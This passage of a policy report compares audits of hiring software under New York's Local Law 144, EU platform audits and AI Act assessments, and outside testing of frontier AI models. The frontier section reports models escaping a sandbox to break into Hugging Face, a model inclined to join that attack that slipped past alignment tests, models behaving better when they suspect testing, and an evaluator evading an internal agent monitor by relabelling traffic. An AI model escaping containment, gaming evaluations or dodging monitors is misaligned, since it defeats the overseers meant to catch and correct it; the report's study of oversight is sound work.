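|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
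| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the same example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979, so an audit by sex alone would show almost no gap. Calculating ratios for combinations of sex and race is one of the law's better features. But the ratio for the 17 Native American women would rise from 0.79 to 0.90 if the employer selected one more of them. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and report the group's numbers. This avoids some misleading figures, but auditors may never report a ratio for the smallest groups.

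For software that scores applicants, the selection rate becomes the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25, but the audited ratio would still be 1.

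The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also doesn't require auditors to check for differences by age or disability, so an audit under a similar housing law would miss the gap for disabled applicants in the housing tool.

An auditor does not count as independent if it has helped to develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, it also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the rules require no particular qualifications.

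The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the figures for each group and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### Searching for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students searched in autumn 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's site. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

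The true rate among ordinary employers may be even lower. The researchers drew their sample from a list to which they had added employers they already knew had published audits. The rest of the list was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

An employer that hasn't published an audit may still be complying with the law. It might not use such software, might have decided its software is exempt, or might have an unfavorable audit it has kept private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

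Employers also have a good reason to hide a bad result. A ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and the city would have to discover the violation before it could fine the employer. Auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the software.

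This makes it hard to trust that the published results represent the market. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, half get a bad result, and 45 of those 50 keep it private. The public would see 55 reports, and 91% would look clean.

Some employers have stopped using the software instead. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers avoiding them, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This may have helped applicants, or left them to human recruiters who are more biased than the software and for whom nobody has to publish impact ratios.

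### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for reports. By November 2024 they had found 44, posted by 31 organisations and covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups, so this percentage is less alarming than it sounds.

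Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results by supposing that everyone unknown belonged to a single group:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

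Suppose an employer selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants it knows are women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and the employer rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If the employer had selected all 40 instead, the ratio would be 1.21.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even then, a single published ratio is too uncertain to establish whether a tool is fair.

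Some audits provide no information about the tool. The city lets auditors use test data when there aren't enough real records, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores put roughly equal shares of every group above the median, however biased the software is.

Auditors can also get larger samples by combining records from several employers that use the same software. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants can then end up publishing results that come largely from employers that interview a much larger share. Several companies' reports on HireVue's tools appeared to contain results from the same analysis, and readers couldn't tell how much of each company's own data was included.

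Compliance with basic requirements was poor even among employers that published audits. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. They could find 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

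### The auditors' side

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. Many of the difficulties it describes arise because the law binds employers, while the vendor usually holds the data. Vendors worried about trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements got in the way. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed.

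The auditors also had too much freedom in choosing data. One said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law doesn't stop a company from leaving out particular periods, although the company has to disclose the choice. Groves and colleagues report that some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which they say the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the country's population is split that way.

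Interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried them out, some advised on fixing problems, and a few certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Several did more than one of these. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they said paid better than audits. Others thought that working closely with a client made the audit better, but accountants would see a self-review threat in that arrangement.

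Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent. Under the final rules, anyone with an employment relationship with the employer doesn't count as an independent auditor, so this looks like a clear violation. A stricter definition wouldn't have prevented it, because nobody was checking compliance with the existing one.

Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law blamed its narrow scope on lobbying by vendors and large employers. Most auditors nevertheless approved of the law's aims, and one compared it to a "first pancake", which always comes out badly. One auditor also reported that, as a side effect, clients had written down how their AI system worked for the first time and started discussing who should have a say in it. This may be a real benefit, but the evidence comes from auditors, who sell the service.

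### A regulator that waits for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. According to Wright and colleagues, it relies on complaints, and the law gives it no power to look for violations itself. Applicants can hardly complain about software that the employer never told them about.

New York's State Comptroller examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller published the results in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100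 Percent Bronx (2025).

RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. The violations are only possible ones because the Comptroller, too, can be unsure whether the law covers a company's software. Even if half of them were lawful, the department would have missed most of the actual violations.

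The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting says the department promised to adopt most of them. DCI is one of the busiest auditors under the law, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

### A fuller audit for the same law

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* shows how much more an auditor could do under the New York law. Khoa Lam and colleagues, who all work for the audit firm BABL AI, call their method a *criterion audit*. The auditor checks a system against a published list of conditions, each of which must be specific enough to determine whether the company has met it.

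The auditor first learns how the software works and how the company uses it. The company then submits evidence for each condition, and the auditor verifies it, for instance by watching staff repeat the bias calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes which conditions the company met and whether the system passed.

The conditions fall under three headings:

- **Disparate impact:** the company must define its data, its groups and what counts as a good outcome for an applicant, then report the impact ratios and, for software that selects people, whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant.
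- **Governance:** someone at the company must be accountable for bias, have enough influence to change the product, and be able to show that they have done the job.
- **Risk assessment:** the company must have identified and evaluated the ways in which the software could be biased.

The findings under each heading are meant to inform the others. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, an auditor should ask whether the company calculated its impact ratios from who reached that page. A ratio based on the top half of a long list would not show disparities in who reached the first page.

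This comes much closer to the Carnegie Mellon requirements than the legal minimum does, because it covers both process and outcomes and gives auditors clear instructions. However, it offers few concrete recommendations, and Lam and colleagues don't provide evidence that it finds more faults than simply calculating ratios.

The choice to have the company run the tests and the auditor check them is also debatable. The stated reason is that auditors who run the tests themselves cannot judge them impartially. That concern is fair, but an auditor who only checks the company's tests may never learn about a test the company chose not to run.

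The law gives employers no reason to pay for this longer audit. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding auditor. They also say that an audit firm puts itself at a commercial disadvantage if it sets standards stricter than the law requires. A company that fails their audit could still comply with the law by publishing the required figures.

The New York law met few of the requirements for assurance. It required audits to examine one kind of outcome at roughly one stage. It defined the calculations clearly but set loose rules about data, and it required neither recommendations nor evidence that the audits reduce discrimination. It set some rules on auditors' independence but none on their competence, and it gave them no right to the vendor's data. Employers had to publish the results on their own websites but didn't have to act on them,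 and there was no central register.

The law's biggest failure was its scope. Better audit methods would have improved the few reports that exist, but they would have made no difference at employers that had declared themselves exempt. Stronger enforcement would have caught some of these employers, but inspectors would still have had to argue about how much weight each one gave to a score. Compliance would be much easier to check if the audit requirement covered any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, as Wright and colleagues suggest.

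### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines algorithms only as part of checking all the companies' main duties under the Act, including how they handle reports of illegal content, explain recommendations to users and assess "systemic risks" such as harm to minors.

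The rules for auditors are much stricter than New York's. An auditor can't have sold related consulting to the platform in the previous 12 months, must promise not to for the next 12, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to relevant data and premises. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform normally has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it won't.

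Large accounting and consulting firms do most of these audits. The audited platform chooses and pays its own auditor. It must also verify that the auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, reports that in the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 platforms received a negative opinion, with Wikipedia the exception. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 negative opinions in the second round, when 23 services had to be audited. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* finds that the rules on content moderation attracted the most negative opinions that year.

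These results are some evidence that auditors don't always flatter the clients who pay them. But Gujarat's pollution auditors, who were also paid by their clients, reported far fewer violations than there were. The platforms' auditors face a regulator that reads the reports and can investigate for itself, and they have valuable reputations to protect. It may also be easier to report a missing entry in a transparency database than to tell a client that its main product harms people.

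However, a platform with a few specific gaps can get the same overall result as one with failings throughout. Compact explains that "negative" includes both qualified opinions, where a company complied except in named respects, and adverse opinions, which are more damning. The weakest-link rule in the Carnegie Mellon prototype has a similar effect. Readers have to look at the conclusions on individual duties to tell such platforms apart.

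Critics are more worried about what the auditors didn't judge. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) finds that the first reports had unjustified gaps and that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law. According to the paper, auditors often failed to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from the recommender systems that choose what users see, and some platforms had defined the benchmarks for their own compliance.

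Many of the duties are broad, which makes compliance hard to audit. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" way. Suppose a platform decides that this means within seven days and meets that target 98% of the time. An auditor can confirm the figure without asking whether seven days is too long for a threat of violence. It is even harder to judge whether a platform has done enough to reduce the effect of its recommendations on teenagers' mental health, because there is no agreed way to measure the effect or to decide how much reduction is enough.

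Accountants have a principled reason not to set the missing criteria themselves, since doing so would be making policy. But letting the platform set them is worse, because the company is then audited against its own goals. The European Commission could publish benchmarks for the duties that are easy to measure, and ask auditors to report evidence on the others without requiring a positive or negative opinion.

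A second weakness is the platforms' own data, whose reliability and completeness have long been in doubt. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) analyses the 19 first-round reports in light of these doubts. An auditor with access to a platform's systems could test its figures, but if auditors mostly check that the company has a procedure for producing them, the doubts will remain.

On paper, the EU rules meet most of the assessor requirements, including access, disclosure and follow-up. The main exception is that clients choose their own auditors. The rules cover process and outcomes and require recommendations, but they lack clear instructions, and nobody has shown that the audits make platforms safer. The scope works well because the Commission names the platforms that must have an audit, so readers can see which ones haven't published a report. Gjorgjiev, for example, reported that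 the second-round reports from Temu and XNXX were missing. Nobody can identify missing reports this way in New York. The main failure so far is in the audit method, particularly the criteria.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Before selling an AI system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Often no outsider takes part in this assessment.

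| High-risk system | Who does the assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the provider fully applies official EU standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems where such standards don't exist or the provider doesn't fully apply them | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
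| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

The outside body is usually a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. It must be independent of the provider, and it can examine the training and test data, run its own tests and, if nothing else is enough, inspect the model itself. These powers are stronger than any New York auditor's, but few of the listed uses require a notified body.

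In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that it built the system and will monitor it as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is first-party assessment, however thorough it is. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as "predominantly self-regulatory".

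If the invented housing agency were in the EU, its ranking software would probably count as high-risk, because public authorities would use it to decide who gets an essential service. The vendor could still assess the software without an outside auditor. The same is true of hiring software, so a vendor whose New York customers need an outside auditor could sell the same product in Paris by declaring its own compliance. But that declaration would have to cover much more than race and sex ratios.

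The Act also lets a provider exempt a system on the high-risk list if it concludes that the system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document its reasons. New York's law has a similar gap, but under the Act a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A vendor of software that ranks individual applicants for jobs or flats therefore could not easily avoid the high-risk rules by saying that a person makes the final decision.

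No results exist yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table. The Act is strong on process and covers much of a system's life, including monitoring after sale. For most uses it doesn't require an independent assessor, and better audit methods can't correct that because it is a choice about scope.

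Much will therefore depend on national authorities, which can demand a provider's documents after a system is on sale. If they wait for complaints, as New York's department did, a housing applicant would have to suspect that a declaration was wrong without seeing the evidence behind it. Authorities could instead use back-checks like Gujarat's, with an outside body repeating some of the self-assessments each year. This would also show how often the declarations are accurate.

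## Outside testing of frontier AI models

New York City and the EU decided by law who needs an audit, but outside testing of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, grew mostly out of private agreements between developers and a small group of testers. These testers have found serious faults. But developers still largely decide what testers can see, and there is little public evidence that developers act on the results.

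### Who tests the models

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still be able to, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

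The other testers include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), nonprofits such as METR, and commercial firms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what many of them look for:

| Tester | What it tests |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and safeguards |
| UK AISI | The same subjects, including attempts to break through the safeguards |
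| SecureBio | Biological risks |
| Pattern Labs | Evading detection, simulated attacks on networks, finding and exploiting software flaws |
| METR | Automating AI research, copying itself without permission, sabotage |
| Apollo Research | Covert and deceptive actions |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in material the model reads, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards |
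| FAR.AI | Jailbreaks, particularly for biological risks |

The list also includes Microsoft's AI Red Team, so an "external" tester can still belong to a company with a large commercial interest in AI.

Some testers are allowed to publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. In other cases, the company publishes its own summary of what the tester found, and readers cannot know what it left out.

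METR labels each of its evaluations to show whether the developer took part. It worked with Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without their involvement. Testers who work uninvited choose their own questions, but they usually have less access and may face legal trouble. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered uninvited testers comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged their research.

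The public can also find it hard to learn what government testers require. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US has an unpublished framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The government handed over 132 pages after a freedom-of-information request, but by his account they revealed very little.

### Why tools for single-purpose systems fit badly

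An assessor of the housing tool knows what the software is for, who its applicants are and what counts as being selected. A frontier model, by contrast, might write a poem for one user and look for weaknesses in a company's network for another. AI Fairness 360 can't calculate a selection rate until someone picks a use. A model card can list the intended uses, but most of the dangerous uses are unintended. Testers of frontier models therefore spend much of their time on the worst a model could do and whether anything would stop it.

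Outside testers also have to test more than the model. OpenAI says an AI agent's performance depends on its *harness*, the surrounding setup that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. Suppose a tester gives an agent 20 steps and no internet connection, and it fails to break into a server. A customer who gives the same model three days and a web browser might succeed. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to specify what claim the setup was meant to test. This is sensible because a test almost never shows that a model cannot do something under any setup.

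Scale makes rare failures matter more. Suppose a tester runs an agent through 300 tasks and it does nothing harmful. Even if those tasks perfectly represent real use, the tester can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful acts is below about 1%:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

An assessor of the housing tool would be very pleased with an error rate of 1%. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week, the same rate could mean 10,000 harmful acts a week.

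AI models can cause harm before they are deployed, but checklists organized by the stages of a system's life are usually written for harm that occurs afterward. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in internal testing escaped their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An assessment scheduled for just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

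### Levels of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues popularised the usual vocabulary for access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Their categories describe what an assessor receives:

| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | How the model behaves on whatever tests the assessor thinks of |
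| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to answering differently |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Whether it has abilities it isn't showing, and whether its safeguards survive retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, data and code from development, and the company's own test results | Whether the developer's account of its work is accurate |

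An assessor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse. White-box access doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights, since the assessor can run tests on the developer's machines.

Most outside testing is still close to black-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that current black-box methods mostly amount to "asking a machine whether it is safe". This undersells them a little, because testers can also observe what a model does, for example by watching an agent break into a practice network.

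The better argument for deeper access is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a task is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the tester will measure:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The tester would understate the real rate by a factor of more than three. If the model writes down its suspicion, a tester who can read its reasoning can at least spot the problem. Apollo Research (2026) argues that testers need white-box access because a model may also be aware of a test without mentioning it. This access lets them use *steering*, which means altering the model's internal activity directly. For instance, they can suppress whatever represents "this is a test" and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but its reasoning seems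 right.

Access to the finished model may not be enough either. During one part of its training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also show worrying behaviour midway through training that is no longer visible later, so a tester who sees only the final version might miss it.

Full access to a model doesn't guarantee that testers will find its faults. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", which was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had full access to the model, so its tests must have been inadequate for this purpose.

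### Putting evaluators inside the company

The o3 and Hacker-Opus examples both appear in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The paper proposes giving outside evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own employees have, usually while the evaluators work in its offices. It focuses mainly on how developers use models internally, for example to write code, run experiments and train other models.

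METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The evaluator could avoid it by changing one setting, which gave an agent's traffic a different label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

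This is fairly good evidence that embedded evaluators can find faults a remote tester would miss. But it comes from one evaluator at one company that agreed to take part, and nobody knows how many faults remained.

The next attempt was less satisfactory. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six after OpenAI agreed to more visits. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

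Charnock and colleagues organise their proposal around seven questions:

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; whether models pursue the goals their developers intend | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
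| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
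| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or the government | The senior employee, then the board; eventually the government in the worst cases |

Timing matters while assessments are voluntary, because developers who choose the date can invite evaluators when they expect good results, much as some New York employers published only favourable audits. Scheduled visits remove that choice but give a company time to tidy up. Charnock and colleagues think unannounced visits would reveal more normal conditions, but worry about the cost of arranging secure access at short notice. Most of that cost disappears if the evaluators already have desks and company laptops.

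Publication is another weak point. The paper allows for an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings while still disclosing that an assessment took place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would see mostly the assessments that went well. Charnock and colleagues recommend against letting developers block findings and would limit redactions to sensitive information. Evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

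Developers have reasons to be cautious about outside testing. An evaluator working in the office may overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. A court can also order a company to produce documents it would prefer to keep private, as a federal court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A company that lets evaluators in takes on these risks, which a competitor can avoid by refusing.

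### What employee-like access does to independence

Embedding evaluators in a company makes them more independent in some ways and less in others. Evaluators who can read internal logs and question engineers depend less on what the company chooses to send them, and they can follow up on a suspicious answer the same day. Bogen judges independence by how much control the developer keeps over the questions and the findings. By that test, an embedded evaluator could score higher than a remote one.

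But an evaluator who eats lunch with the monitoring team every day will probably find it harder to write that the team's monitoring is poor. The evaluator may also hope for a job at the company or want to be invited back. If evaluators recommend a fix and then check whether it works, as Charnock and colleagues want, they are partly judging their own advice.

The paper adopts the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on editorial control, payment and conflicts of interest, and adds waiting periods before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor. It also suggests rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. These are good rules, but the colleagues' organisation would also want to keep its access. A different organisation would be a better reviewer, especially if it repeated a random sample of the tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

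Other industries accept this closeness. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant, and the main banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with assets over $500 billion. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas an evaluator works at an AI company only with the company's agreement, and a contract can protect this access only until it expires. Embedding evaluators without a legal right of access should produce more information, but it doesn't remove their main reason to be lenient.

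### What developers want from outsiders

In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the leading developers describe outside assessment as a way to confirm claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, test the same thing by a different method, and supplement their own expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that outside testers protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent.

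These are reasonable purposes. A second method is especially useful when the first might be faulty, as with Hacker-Opus. But the Forum describes practices its members follow "where appropriate". Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies say "as appropriate", and OpenAI's says "when available and feasible". Each company can therefore decide that an outside assessment of its most worrying model isn't appropriate.

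Developers have some grounds for wanting that discretion. Few organisations can test for biological weapons risks competently, and a careless one could leak dangerous information or the means to steal a model. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is refusing for these reasons or to hide something embarrassing. Requiring the company to state its reasons, as Charnock and colleagues propose for requests within an assessment, would help outsiders tell the difference and would take very little effort.

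By September 2026, some developers were going further than the Forum's report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees US brokers.

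Doubts remain despite these offers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

### Do companies act on the findings?

The most direct evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It collects reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looks for public signs that companies or policymakers responded to them.

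They narrowed the findings down in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings, based on evidence, about an identifiable model or developer, which might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

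The study used frontier developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard. This makes it harder for companies to complain that someone else's standards were unfair. It also means the study doesn't count harms that the frameworks leave out, however serious they are.

A company response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

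It would therefore be wrong to say that companies ignored 86% of what testers told them. The figure covers 179 of the 1,120 findings, and it measures public responses. For a response to appear in the count, the company must both act and say publicly why it acted:

visible response rate = (share of findings the company acts on) × (share of those actions it documents and attributes)

The visible rate was 25 out of 179, or 14%. Many different levels of actual response could produce it:

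| If companies document and attribute this share of their fixes | They acted on this share of the findings |
|---|---|
| 14% | 100% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 14% |

Companies have innocent reasons to stay quiet about fixes. Describing a fix can help an attacker find what remains unfixed. A new version of a model changes so much at once that engineers may not know which change solved the problem. Lawyers may object to a public statement that the company knew about a hazard. METR reported that Anthropic had fixed the bug in its monitoring within a day, but under the Belfer definition this would count only if Anthropic itself had documented the fix and credited the finding.

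Some developers may not have known about a finding, since testers don't always involve them. Developers also had little time to respond to findings from summer 2026 before the study came out in November.

The count could also be too generous because the study looked at what companies documented and didn't test the fixes, so it could include safeguards that don't work. It also depends on judgements about what was "proportionate". These problems probably don't change the overall result much. Even if the researchers had wrongly rejected 20 responses, 75% of the findings would still lack a qualifying response.

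Documented binding action by policymakers was even rarer. The study found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved a binding measure. This count could also miss effects that take years, such as a later law influenced by a finding that a legislator mentioned in a hearing. Still, evaluators can't currently expect a serious finding to force anyone to act.

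Casper also co-wrote both of the 2026 papers by Charnock and colleagues that call for deeper access, so he is not a neutral observer of the field. However, the study cautiously concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify. This shows a serious lack of accountability, but doesn't establish how many of the faults remain.

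Someone could check fairly cheaply whether the faults remain by repeating the original tests on current models for a random sample of, say, 50 of the 154 findings. If 40 of those faults had gone, the main problem would be poor communication, but if 40 remained, the problem would be much more serious.

### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study compares evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal arrangements for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those sectors, could make AI companies respond more consistently.

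Charnock and colleagues' account of several of these industries shows how large the gap is. In the United States, a meat plant can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. Inspectors can visit food and drug factories without warning. These inspectors work for the state or under its authority, whereas METR can only publish a report, and sometimes needs the company's agreement on its contents.

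Some practices from these industries would not transfer well. A meat inspector knows roughly what contaminated meat looks like, while testers of frontier models still disagree about how to measure deception. Giving an evaluator the power to halt a model's release based on an immature test could do a lot of damage. Even with immature tests, though, frontier developers could be required to answer significant findings, as large platforms in the EU must after a critical audit. Their silence would then be much easier to interpret.

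### The White House accord

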